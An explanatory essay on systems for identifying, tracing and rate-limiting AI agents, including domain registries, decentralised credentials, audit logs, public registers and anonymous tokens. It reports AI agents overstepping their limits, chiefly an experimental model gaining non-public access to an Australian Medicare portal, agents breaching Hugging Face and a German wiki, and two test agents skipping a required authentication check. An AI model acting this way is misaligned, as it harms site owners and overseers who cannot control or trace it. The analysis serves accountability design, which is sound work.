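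A program that connects to an ANS agent can choose one of three levels of checking. At Bronze, it checks the website certificate. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's signed records. At Gold, it also checks the log. When the agent is the one connecting, as in the Lisbon booking, the hotel can ask for its identity certificate and check it against the private authority. The hotel then knows the agent's domain and declared version, but it still needs a delegated token to learn what the user allowed.

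Even Gold doesn't show that a domain belongs to the company a checker has in mind. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a payment agent that must send $50,000 to a supplier, while a fraudster runs a look-alike domain with a valid website certificate. But the fraudster could register an agent at that domain, because the minimum registration requires only control of the domain, and that agent would pass at all three levels. The payment agent would need to already know the supplier's real domain, or require proof of which company is behind the domain, which ANS leaves optional.

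The version number has a similar weakness. Operators must register every change to an agent's code, but the authority sees only the changes they declare, so an operator could replace its model without reporting it and keep the old certificate.

### How an ANS agent loses its name

The roots of trust in ANS are the registration authority, the private certificate authority and the domain name system beneath them. An operator can ask the registration authority to revoke its agent. The registration authority must revoke a registration when the domain changes hands, and it also does so when checks of the domain keep failing. Outside monitors can report suspicious changes to an agent's records, but they can't revoke anything. If several monitors agree and the registration authority confirms the problem, it first tells search services to hide the agent, and it can undo this later.

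Courtney and colleagues leave judging agents' behavior to scoring services separate from the authority, so an agent that cheats its customers could keep its name as long as the same party controls the domain.

A revocation appears in the log, and the private certificate authority should update its public status records within five minutes. A checker that consults either one will see the revocation. But an agent can also present a stored receipt from the log, which saves the checker a query. The receipt proves that the registration entered the log, but it would not show a later revocation.

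Courtney and colleagues intend for anyone to be able to run a registration authority, but they leave a federation of authorities to future work, and one company may run both the authority and the log. If an attacker took over that company, no independent party would catch forged entries unless the log's roots also went to an outside ledger, as the draft proposes.

The software is also young. CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found mock cryptography in the reference code. DNSid, a rival to ANS from the domain company Identity Digital (2026), focuses on who owns an agent. Both projects come from companies that make money from domain names, although an operator can name its agents under a domain it already has.

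### Credentials an agent can carry

An agent can also have an identity that no domain registrar controls. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a string that points to a document containing the agent's public keys. The document may sit on a shared ledger or an ordinary web server, depending on the type of DID. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) note that an agent with a ledger-based DID can replace its keys without asking a certificate authority.

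Anyone can create a DID, so the agent also needs credentials from other parties, which it keeps in a digital wallet. A site can check the signatures on these credentials without contacting the issuer. *AgentDID* (Xu and Liu, 2026) proposes that the site also check the agent's current state, such as whether its capabilities are still valid.

Three systems use portable identities in quite different ways.

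GLEIF's verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) is a signed form of the 20-character code that identifies companies in financial reporting. GLEIF authorises issuers, which verify companies and give them vLEIs. A company can then sign credentials for people in particular roles, and could do the same for an agent. To check an agent's credential, a hotel would follow the signatures from the agent to the company and then to GLEIF.

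KYA-OS is a toolkit for agents that use MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools. A person or company signs a credential that states what the agent may do, and the tool's server checks it. Otsuka and colleagues report that MCP-I, the specification behind KYA-OS, went to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026.

ERC-8004 is a proposal for three public registries on the Ethereum blockchain. One lists agents, another holds feedback from their clients, and the third records the results of outside checks. To register an agent, someone creates a blockchain token that points to a description of it. Whoever owns the token controls the entry.

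| System | Root of trust | Who can revoke | How sites find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLEI | GLEIF | Whoever issued the credential, at each level | They consult the issuer's signed record |
| KYA-OS | Whoever signed the delegation, and whoever verified that signer | The signer | They check a published status list |
| ERC-8004 | The blockchain's record of who owns the entry | Only the owner can change or transfer it | They read the registries |

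A status list is a long row of bits, one for each credential, and the issuer withdraws a credential by changing its bit. A site downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't tell which agent the site is checking. If the site uses an old copy, it will miss any credentials withdrawn since the download.

The vLEI is the most useful of the three for tracing, because its chain of credentials ends at a registered company. But a hobbyist has no such company, and GLEIF has authority over every issuer, so an issuer that GLEIF drops can no longer vouch for anyone. Under ERC-8004, no issuer can keep an operator out, but none can remove a fraudster either. Someone with bad feedback can abandon the entry and register again, or create fake clients to leave praise.

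### What the standards still lack

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources in their survey of agent identity and judged ten standards and official documents. Only SPIFFE with WIMSE earned the verdict "available", and that covers identity alone, not permissions. They found five gaps:

- **Intent.** A valid credential can't show whether hostile text has taken over the agent.
- **Delegation.** No protocol in use can prove which person authorised an action at the third or fourth step of a chain. In a survey by the software company Gravitee, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents.
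- **Copies.** An operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent under one credential, for example to inflate its score in a reputation system.
- **Oversight.** Organisations in the Gravitee survey reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, yet on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.
- **Cost.** If every agent checks every other, the number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. A thousand agents form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million.

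The delegation gap matters most to supporters of open credentials, because a system with many issuers has many boundaries between companies. Otsuka and colleagues believe that engineering alone can't close any of the five gaps. That seems too pessimistic about delegation, since Reece's requirements describe fairly precisely what a working protocol would have to do. Their claim is more plausible for the intent gap, which having more issuers doesn't help close.

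### When agents run the checks themselves

Standards depend on someone carrying out the checks. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues tested what happens when language models control those checks. They built two separate domains, each with two agents, and gave every agent a DID, a wallet and tools for signing and verifying credentials. They also gave the models written instructions on which steps to follow, and the models decided when to use each tool.

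The team tested three processes. In two of them, agents within one domain had to authenticate each other before one issued a credential to the other. In the third, agents had to authenticate each other across the two domains, which used different software frameworks. For each model, the team ran the first two processes 100 times each and the third 10 times. They mention five models but name four: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller "mini" version of each.

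Only one of the more than 800 runs produced a serious security failure. In that run, one agent failed to authenticate, and the two agents agreed that a one-way check was enough to issue the credential, although their instructions required checks in both directions.

Ordinary mistakes were far more common. Agents forgot data they had already received, waited forever for messages, or misspelled fields in a credential, which broke its signature. GPT-4.1 completed the second and third processes almost every time but often failed at the first, even though the instructions were nearly identical. The researchers attributed part of the difference to how the two frameworks supplied the tools.

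These models are well behind today's, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The design lesson is still relevant. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code, which can't be persuaded to skip a step, pass the credentials along. The model would decide whether to share them and how to interpret their contents.

### Many issuers and no master switch

If a hotel accepts twenty issuers, a fraudster only has to fool the least careful one. The designs above vary widely in what they check. A vLEI issuer verifies a company, an ANS authority verifies control of a domain, and ERC-8004 doesn't verify the owner at all. Otsuka and colleagues add that in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, operators write their own descriptions of their agents. A valid signature on that description shows only who wrote it.

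Supporters reply that sites can ask for stronger evidence when more is at stake. A hotel might quote prices to any agent with a verified domain but require a vLEI before accepting a large booking without a deposit. A trust anchor could set such rules for a whole industry and drop careless issuers.

This is a good answer as long as someone maintains the rules. The OpenID Foundation group expects large organisations to write their own rules and smaller ones to adopt ready-made sets, an approach it calls "trust-as-a-service". A small guesthouse would then rely on somebody else's list, much as it does with Cloudflare, but it could switch to another list without the agents having to replace their credentials.

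The reply is weaker on revocation. If someone steals an honest operator's key, the operator can cancel tokens and ask issuers to withdraw credentials, and short expiry times limit the damage. Short expiry times don't help when the operator is dishonest, because its server keeps issuing new tokens. An issuer or trust anchor can withdraw its support, but this affects only sites that rely on that issuer or anchor, and the operator can look for another.

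Supporters can fairly say that this also protects operators from a wrong decision, since no single company could shut an agent out of a fifth of the web. That is probably a good tradeoff in a dispute over a hotel bill, but it is a bad one when an agent is testing stolen cards at a thousand shops. Shared signals could warn the shops that subscribe, but each would still have to decide what to do, and the others would get no warning.

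Open standards don't guarantee open access. Otsuka and colleagues warn that if sites turn away every agent without strong credentials, they will favour organisations that can afford staff to manage them, whether or not those organisations deserve more trust. DIDs don't solve this, because somebody must still run the trust frameworks and revocation lists. Otsuka and colleagues suggest keeping the strictest checks for the riskiest actions. Under that approach, a student's home-made agent could look up rooms in Lisbon but might still be unable to book one.

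## The case for public registers and access by regulators

Platforms and open-credential systems both leave the most useful records with private companies. A third camp, largely governance researchers and lawyers, objects that agents can harm people who have no contract with the operator and no right to see its logs. The operator may also prefer not to disclose what happened. This camp wants a public or independent body to keep a register linking agents to legally responsible people or companies, or investigators to have a right to see the private records, or both.

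### Harm to people outside the contract

A hotel that accepts agents can set terms for their operators and complain to Cloudflare when one cheats. The owner of a website that an agent attacks has usually agreed to nothing, and may not know an agent was responsible. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier that year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

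Anthropic, like OpenAI, has said little. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, but it has not named them.

Sometimes the company doesn't know about an incident either. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation say OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. A duty to report incidents would not have helped until OpenAI noticed, but Hugging Face could have used an identifier on the agents' requests to find out whom to call.

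### An identifier that leads to someone

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed such an identifier for users who cannot verify a system's safety certification, investigators who do not know whom to investigate after an incident, and anyone who needs a malfunctioning system shut down but does not know whom to contact.

Chan and colleagues compare IDs for AI systems to IDs for aircraft. An aircraft's ID can pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. An AI system's ID would likewise identify one instance, such as a single chat session, and link to information about the system behind it, which anyone about to deal with that instance could look up. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

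They sketch an ID scheme for the companies that deploy AI systems rather than calling for a single state register, and they expect other parties' demand for IDs to encourage adoption. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes IDs in a larger set of tools outside the agent. Other tools would bind an agent's actions to a legal identity, collect incident reports, and undo harmful actions where possible. In the Lisbon booking, these tools would identify who must answer for the €210 room, record the complaint and cancel the reservation.

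IDs would be especially useful when incidents repeat. If Hugging Face and the owner of the German wiki had each filed a report that included an ID, an investigator could have quickly seen that both sets of agents belonged to OpenAI. A register could also show different details to different people. A hotel might learn only that an agent has a responsible operator, while an investigator with a court order could see the operator's name and the instance's history.

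Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that permission. They propose an independent registry that ties every agent to at least one legal person, and they would require agents to be registered before taking part in the economy. Each agent would also carry legal terms that software checks as the agent acts.

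Blycha and colleagues call revocation in this system a "legal kill switch", but it would work only where sites and other agents check the registry. They acknowledge that participants outside the framework are a limit, and they leave open how to govern the registry, which matters a great deal if an agent cannot trade without it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. Gibson (2026) recounts in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it gained non-public access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's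 public health insurance system.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal, which the government agency Services Australia runs |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
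| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 23 September. OpenAI had taken up to 54 days to find it and another 29 to report it. The company apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

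According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data.

Outsiders could not check what the agent had done. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a statement on 28 September it said the model had retrieved credentials, run commands and written files.

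Whether the agent had hacked the portal was itself in dispute. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that archived code from the site directed visitors to an entry point that required no login. The agent may therefore have simply followed the site's directions. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, which could have helped settle the matter.

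### Who could have traced the agent in June

OpenAI was in the best position to do so. It eventually found the breach by reviewing past training and evaluation runs, so it already had the evidence. If it had been watching for such behaviour in June, it could have linked the portal to the run within hours. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review.

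Services Australia could have noticed that something was wrong, because the agent sent commands through the portal's public interface and created a test file on its server. If the agency kept server logs, it could have checked when the requests arrived and from which internet address. But an address often identifies only an intermediary. OpenAI's agents, for example, used third-party browsing and download services to collect data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The institute would first have had to ask those services which customer had made the requests.

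If the agent had carried an identifier from a public register, Services Australia could have skipped these steps by looking it up on 19 June and contacting OpenAI that day. But OpenAI would have had to register an experimental model, and equipment outside the model's control would have had to attach the identifier, because an agent that looks for ways around obstacles can't be trusted to label itself. Someone at the agency would also have had to read the logs, and the agency took a day and a half to notice an email.

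A simpler rule would have prevented much of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to notify affected organisations within three days of discovering a breach, Services Australia would have known by mid-August without any register. The register's extra value is in the weeks before OpenAI found the breach.

### What existing laws reach

Most existing rules cover AI products or the companies that provide them, and few help someone identify the agent behind a request.

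The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on access and on stopping AI systems. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must register most of these systems in an EU database and build them to log events automatically. Authorities can demand logs from a provider, but only those under the provider's control. A human overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure, and authorities can order a provider to withdraw a system from the market. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026.

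These powers would be of little help to the hotel in Lisbon. The database lists systems, so the hotel could not use it to find out which running agent made a booking, and an ordinary travel-booking agent would probably not count as high-risk. The act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. If a European agency had been in Services Australia's position, the act might therefore not have covered the model.

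California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably have met neither test.

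Blycha and colleagues note that California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but only long after the event.

China requires providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, it has also required providers to put identifying data inside AI-generated files. That data can help trace a fake photograph to a service, but it doesn't identify an agent that books a room or reads a database. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit what their agents can reach and to keep people accountable for them. The framework is voluntary, so it gives regulators no new power to see records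 or stop an agent.

An Australian taskforce is examining whether the Medicare breach was illegal and whether current law is adequate. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, told a defence conference in August that AI agents need "a common identity system", which the government does not yet have across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). An agent's identity would help determine what it may do with government data. Cossa's office planned to begin pilots in the fall. He was not proposing a public register of commercial agents or a right for regulators to trace them.

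### Audit records that outsiders could check

A legal right to see records does little to help regulators if each company keeps them in a different form. Kühlewind and Birkholz want to solve this with AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), the proposal for signed records under a shared identifier. They define four kinds of record, each preserving what would be a different part of the Lisbon booking.

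| Record | What it captures | In the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, replies, approvals and refusals | The user asks for a refundable room at up to €150 a night |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and with what limits | The travel agent gives the payment task to the subagent |
| Action | What happened at the service where the action took effect | The subagent pays €210 a night |
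| Authorisation transition | Each change in permission, including revocation and expiry | The user cancels the travel agent's access at 10:00 |

Together, the records could show whether the travel agent failed to pass on the €150 limit or the subagent ignored it. Replaying the authorisation records in order would also show what each agent was allowed to do at any moment.

The design uses receipts to stop a company from rewriting its records after a complaint. An auditing service signs each important record and sends it to a transparency log like the one in ANS, which returns a receipt. If the operator later produces a different version, an auditor can compare it with the logged version. A record can also carry attestation evidence.

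A receipt proves that a record existed in a certain form, but not that it was true. If the subagent falsely reported a price of €150 and the log accepted the record, the receipt would still be valid. The auditor would need the hotel's own record to detect the false price. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want services to record requests as they received them, without relying on the agent's account.

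One or more audit stores would hold the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent service to do the auditing, because an agent that records itself cannot give outsiders strong proof. They also allow an arrangement in which each operator runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the stores of the agents it deals with. This would be cheaper but would require more trust in the operators.

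Under AUDIT, only an "authorized auditor" could retrieve the records, perhaps by searching for a particular agent, user or period. The design does not specify who authorises the auditor. A bank could appoint its own accountants and never give a regulator access, so a regulator would still need a legal or contractual right to the records. AUDIT also leaves real-time enforcement out of scope, so it would help a regulator trace an agent after the fact but not stop one.

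The proposal is at an early stage. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session of up to two hours, expecting about 100 people, and hoped to form a working group. The request listed overlaps with six other areas of IETF work, including OAuth, WIMSE and Web Bot Auth. After the refusal in July, supporters had to wait until November for a session. Participants in such a session discuss whether to start the work but do not approve a standard.

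### Surveillance and political control

A complete record of an agent's actions also records much of what its user does. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that the privacy danger Flanagan describes is real. Even without the text of a conversation, the shared identifier can reveal roughly how large a task was and who took part earlier. The existence of a log entry is enough to show that an interaction took place at a certain time.

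Several measures can protect users' privacy. The log can store only a hash of a conversation, while the text stays elsewhere under stricter control. An operator can encrypt the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or use a different identifier for each service. These measures would work fairly well against a service, such as a hotel, that tries to learn more about a user. They protect less against the auditor, who must be able to link the records to do the job. People who object to anyone having that ability would prefer credentials that prove an agent's good standing without identifying its user.

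A government could also misuse the register. It could revoke the registration of a newspaper's research agent, or search the records to find out who had asked an agent about a protest. Supporters can reply that no single office needs all these powers. One body could keep the register, another could hold the records, and a court could approve each search. The register could also list operators but not users, and a public log of revocations would make it harder to remove an agent quietly.

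Such safeguards depend on courts that can refuse the government. A country with independent courts might reasonably accept the risk, but a technical standard also spreads to countries without them. That is a good reason to keep users' names out of the register from the start, so that officials have no list of users to misuse.

### Foreign operators and failed registers

The Medicare case also crossed a border, since the portal was in Australia but the operator and its logs belonged to an American company. OpenAI, which had a reputation and a large business to protect, said it would send its chief strategy officer to appear before the Australian parliament. An anonymous operator abroad would have little reason to reply to an email.

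Supporters answer that a country can set conditions for access to its own services even where it can't punish an agent's operator. Australian sites could refuse consequential requests from unregistered agents, and Australia could recognise other countries' registers. Governments have imposed comparable rules before. US law requires phone companies to authenticate calls, and EU law requires browsers to recognise certain web certificates.

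This would pressure companies that want Australian customers. It would do much less against an agent that breaks in, because a site can't enforce a registration rule on a visitor that has bypassed its checks. An attacker can also run a downloaded model on a home computer and never register it. The register would mostly help sites recognise agents whose operators accept responsibility, leaving the sites fewer unknown visitors to examine.

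A central register could fail. If it went offline, sites that insisted on a fresh check would turn away every agent. If someone stole its signing key, the thief could approve fraudulent agents or revoke thousands of honest ones. Kühlewind and Birkholz do not assume that any one log is safe enough, so where the stakes justify it, they would register records with several logs and check that the logs agree.

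Stored copies of the register would let sites keep working during an outage, though with the usual delay in revocation. If the register were used only for tracing, an outage would delay investigations but would not stop any agent.

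## The case for proving good standing without an identity

Any system that lets an investigator trace an agent also lets someone trace the person who sent it. A fourth camp holds that websites seldom need this ability and that nobody should build it into the web. It includes Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Eric Rescorla and Richard Barnes, who have drafted a proposal at the IETF. Open-web advocates such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also object to identifying bots but may not support the same remedy.

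That remedy is the anonymous credential, which proves a fact about its holder without revealing the holder's identity or letting anyone link its separate uses. An agent could show the Lisbon hotel that it had stayed within a limit on requests, and the hotel would learn almost nothing else from the credential.

### What a site needs to know

Bots do much of their harm through volume, for example by posting spam, trying stolen passwords on thousands of accounts or flooding a site with requests. Mozilla's *PACT*, by the cryptography engineer Dennis Jackson, argues that a site could prevent such abuse by limiting each visitor's requests, without knowing who the visitors are. The limit has to depend on something scarce, or a blocked visitor could return as a new one. A paid subscription or a phone number would work, because an ordinary user already has one but an attacker would need thousands.

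Sites now use cruder methods to keep bots out. One is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that bots solve faster and more reliably than people do. Many sites therefore ask for an email address or a login, or tell visitors to switch off their VPN, so people who protect their privacy fare worst. A site that can't tell one person's shopping agent from a flood of bots will often block both.

Identifying agents also carries the privacy risk that Flanagan illustrates with the traveller's flight search. An agent's requests can reveal a person's goals and constraints, and which decisions the person is willing to hand over. A site can identify the software without identifying its user, but the information it collects to decide whether to trust the software may reveal who the user is.

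### Who an approved list would leave out

In *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, published first on its own blog and then in Techdirt, EFF accepts that overloaded sites need protection but calls the plan to identify bots by signature dangerous. A site that can reliably tell bots apart can block competitors and dissidents as easily as attackers. If it admits only bots on an approved list, it can also charge for a place on that list. EFF expects such fees to shut out researchers, archivists and startups that can't pay. It also fears for journalists who use automated tools to investigate discrimination, and for accessibility tools that people with disabilities rely on.

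Some readers who run websites were unconvinced. One challenged EFF to propose something better, arguing that researchers also lose access to a site when it closes because it can't afford the traffic. Someone replying for Techdirt said it takes no real steps to block AI scrapers and has had little trouble.

These anecdotes don't establish how common the problem is, but large sites do get a lot of bot traffic. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites a Wikimedia figure that bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic. EFF's essay offers such sites no way to limit bots. Anonymous credentials might give them one, and would also make it harder for a site to single out the bots it dislikes.

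### How PACT works

The best-known proposal is PACT, short for Private Access Control Tokens. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced it in June 2026, but The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that they gave no date for deployment. Schlesinger (2026) describes a workshop the month before at Cloudflare's London office, where participants drew up the design. Their priority was to spare people repeated checks, and they decided this should cover AI agents in browsers.

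PACT builds on Privacy Pass, an existing protocol in which an issuer signs a token without seeing it. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains the method. The user's software picks a random number, called a nullifier, and disguises it mathematically before sending it to the issuer. The issuer signs the disguised number, and the software then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number. A site checks the signature and records the number so that nobody can use the token twice. Even if the site and the issuer compare records, they can't tell from the token who received it.

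However, a site can't cancel one user's remaining tokens. Someone who receives 100 tokens and attacks a site with the first can still use the other 99.

PACT addresses this by separating the Anchors, which vouch for users, from the Moderators, which enforce limits. Suppose the Lisbon traveller subscribes to a VPN and uses an agent that runs in the browser:

1. The VPN company acts as an Anchor. It gives the traveller's browser a batch of Endorsements, which are single-use tokens showing that an Anchor trusts the holder.
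2. The agent visits the hotel's site for the first time. The site's Moderator, which may be the site itself or a company serving many sites, lists the Anchors it accepts.
3. The browser spends one Endorsement and proves that an Anchor on the list signed it. In return, the Moderator issues a Credential with a starting balance.
4. With later requests, the agent presents the Credential. The Moderator checks that the balance is high enough and sends back a replacement with an updated balance.

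The proof in step 3 hides which Anchor signed the Endorsement. Otherwise the hotel could learn that the traveller had an account with a particular clinic or dating site, and a person's full set of Anchors could be distinctive enough to identify them.

*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), one of the IETF drafts behind PACT, does this with a "1-of-n" proof. In a typical proof of this kind, the browser supplies an answer for every Anchor key on the list. It can calculate a genuine answer only for the key that signed its Endorsement, so it fabricates the rest. The Moderator can check that at least one answer is genuine but can't tell which. If the list has 20 Anchors, the Moderator learns only that one of the 20 vouched for the visitor.

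Because of this secrecy, the Moderator can't tell a bank's Endorsement from a free email service's, so it must give every newcomer the same balance. Mozilla expects Moderators to set that balance to suit the weakest Anchor they accept. To help them find weak Anchors, Mozilla proposes adding up encrypted reports, which would show roughly how much abuse came through each Anchor without exposing individual users.

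The design is at an early stage. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) still lacks its section on these reports, and no IETF working group had adopted the draft by August 2026.

### Spending a balance of ten

The Credential could take the form of an Anonymous Credit Token, which holds a hidden number of credits. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, give the rule for updating it. If the Credential holds c credits, the agent puts up s of them and the Moderator returns t, then:

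new balance = c − s + t, where s ≤ c and t ≤ s

Suppose the hotel's Moderator gives every visitor 10 credits and takes 4 with each request. It returns 3 after an ordinary request and none after a suspicious one. An agent that begins testing stolen cards soon runs out of credits.

| Request | Balance before | Put up | Returned | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up room prices | 10 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
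| Tries a card, which fails | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Tries a second card, which fails | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tries a third card | 1 | Cannot put up 4 | None | Refused |

The Moderator never sees the agent's balance. At the first request, the agent must prove that putting up 4 credits won't leave it with a negative balance. It would have 6 left, which is a sum of different powers of two (4 + 2). The agent proves that such a sum exists without revealing it. A negative number can't be written this way, so the Moderator learns only that the agent had at least 4 credits.

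The agent also can't go back to an earlier balance. Each presentation reveals the old Credential's nullifier, which the Moderator records. If the agent presented the 9-credit Credential again after losing credits, the Moderator would recognise the nullifier and refuse. The replacement Credential has a new nullifier that the Moderator hasn't seen, so the Moderator can't use it to link one request to the next.

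The Moderator revokes a Credential by declining to renew it. If the first failed payment were clearly part of an attack, the Moderator could accept the Credential and send back no replacement. The agent would then have nothing to present, even though it had just had 9 credits. The refusal takes effect at the next request, without waiting for a token to expire or a cached key to refresh. But the revocation applies only at sites that use the same Moderator.

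Cloudflare notes that blocking someone based on one request is risky, because attack patterns may appear only across many requests. A shrinking balance lets a Moderator respond to repeated suspicious behaviour without keeping a record of the user.

The method needs more computing power than ordinary Privacy Pass. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took about 1.8 milliseconds to check a Credential and prepare its replacement, nearly 50 times as long as checking the most widely used kind of Privacy Pass token. An agent must also wait for each replacement before it can use the Credential again, which would slow software that sends many requests at once. Because t can't exceed s, this rule never lets a balance grow, but Mozilla wants Moderators to reward good behaviour with more access. Schlesinger and colleagues have not settled how to combine the rule with such rewards.

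A dishonest Moderator could try to use the balance to recognize a returning user. It might give one user exactly 7,341 credits, then take one credit at a time during a later visit until the Credential failed. Schlesinger and colleagues want browsers to prevent this by limiting how many times they present the Credential in one visit. Internet addresses and the timing of replies can also identify users, and the Credential hides neither.

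### Anonymous credentials for bots

PACT's designers mainly had people and their browsers in mind. Rescorla and Barnes adapt the same architecture to crawlers and other bots as Anonymous Bot Authentication (ABA). An ABA Anchor vets a bot before endorsing it, perhaps by checking that the operator is a registered company or owns a domain, or simply by charging $100.

ABA also lets a bot reuse an Endorsement. Under PACT's single-use scheme, a crawler that visited a million sites with separate Moderators would need a million Endorsements. With ABA, the bot keeps one Endorsement and proves to each Moderator that it has one, without showing it. The proof produces a number, called a nullifier, that depends on the Moderator's domain and the current time period. If the bot asks the same Moderator for a second Credential in that period, the proof produces the same number and the Moderator refuses.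 Every other Moderator gets a different number, so Moderators can't link the bot's requests by comparing numbers. Rescorla and Barnes point out that the current MoLE draft doesn't appear to include the Moderator's identity in this calculation, an omission that could prevent reuse.

An ABA site normally learns which Anchor vouched for a bot, so it can give a higher limit to bots from an Anchor that suits heavy traffic. But it can't use the credential to treat one of that Anchor's bots differently from another. The system can also hide which Anchor vouched for a bot within a group of Anchors with equivalent checks.

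This answers part of EFF's objection. A news site couldn't use ABA to reject one critical researcher while admitting everyone else with the same Anchor. But it could still accept only Anchors whose members pay for access, a condition Rescorla and Barnes say ABA could enforce, so a startup without money might still be excluded.

### Decentralised, anonymous or accountable

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a "rate limit trilemma", in which a system for limiting requests can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked visitor can return as someone new. Accounts and logins add accountability but remove anonymity. Cloudflare thinks a system that is both anonymous and accountable would probably need someone to set and enforce rules, and knows of no widely deployed system that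 makes the same party both anonymous and accountable.

PACT's backers want any site with a suitable relationship to its users to be able to become an Anchor. They also want Moderators to choose which Anchors to trust, and misbehaving visitors to lose access but stay anonymous.

Whether this works depends on how many Endorsements an attacker can collect. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate the attacker's total access as X × E, where X is the number of requests allowed before a Moderator cuts off a Credential and E is the number of Endorsements. Under the hotel's rules above, an attacker who skipped the price search could test two cards with each Credential. The attacker could test 10 cards with one Endorsement from each of five Anchors, or 100 cards with 50 Endorsements.

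Each additional Anchor therefore helps honest newcomers get in and makes individual users harder to identify, but it also gives attackers another possible source of Endorsements. A Moderator could accept only a few strict Anchors, but that would make it less open. If it accepted just one, it would know which Anchor had vouched for every visitor. PACT lets each Moderator choose its own compromise but doesn't resolve the trilemma.

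A critic writing on the blog ai.rud.is (2026) expects people to farm tokens, a new kind of abuse at the Anchors, and fears that the remedy would be hardware attestation, the approach behind Google's abandoned Web Environment Integrity. Cloudflare says that developers should stop if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works. That test is sensible, but many sites might already depend on the system by the time it failed the test.

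### What an investigator would lose

PACT also uses "accountability" in a narrow sense. A bad agent can lose access, but neither the site nor a regulator can learn from its Credential who ran it, even with a court order. The Anchor knows its customers and the Moderator knows what happened at the site, but the design prevents them from connecting the two even if they cooperate. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that controls based on an abuser's identity are "incompatible with anonymous authentication". ABA therefore can't support lists of blocked bots or audits of what a particular bot did.

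The Anchor can't easily discipline its own customers either. If a VPN subscriber attacks the hotel, the Moderator can't tell the VPN company which subscriber did it. The Moderator can stop accepting the company's Endorsements, but that would hurt every honest subscriber who needs a new Credential, much as delisting a shared agent hurts all its users.

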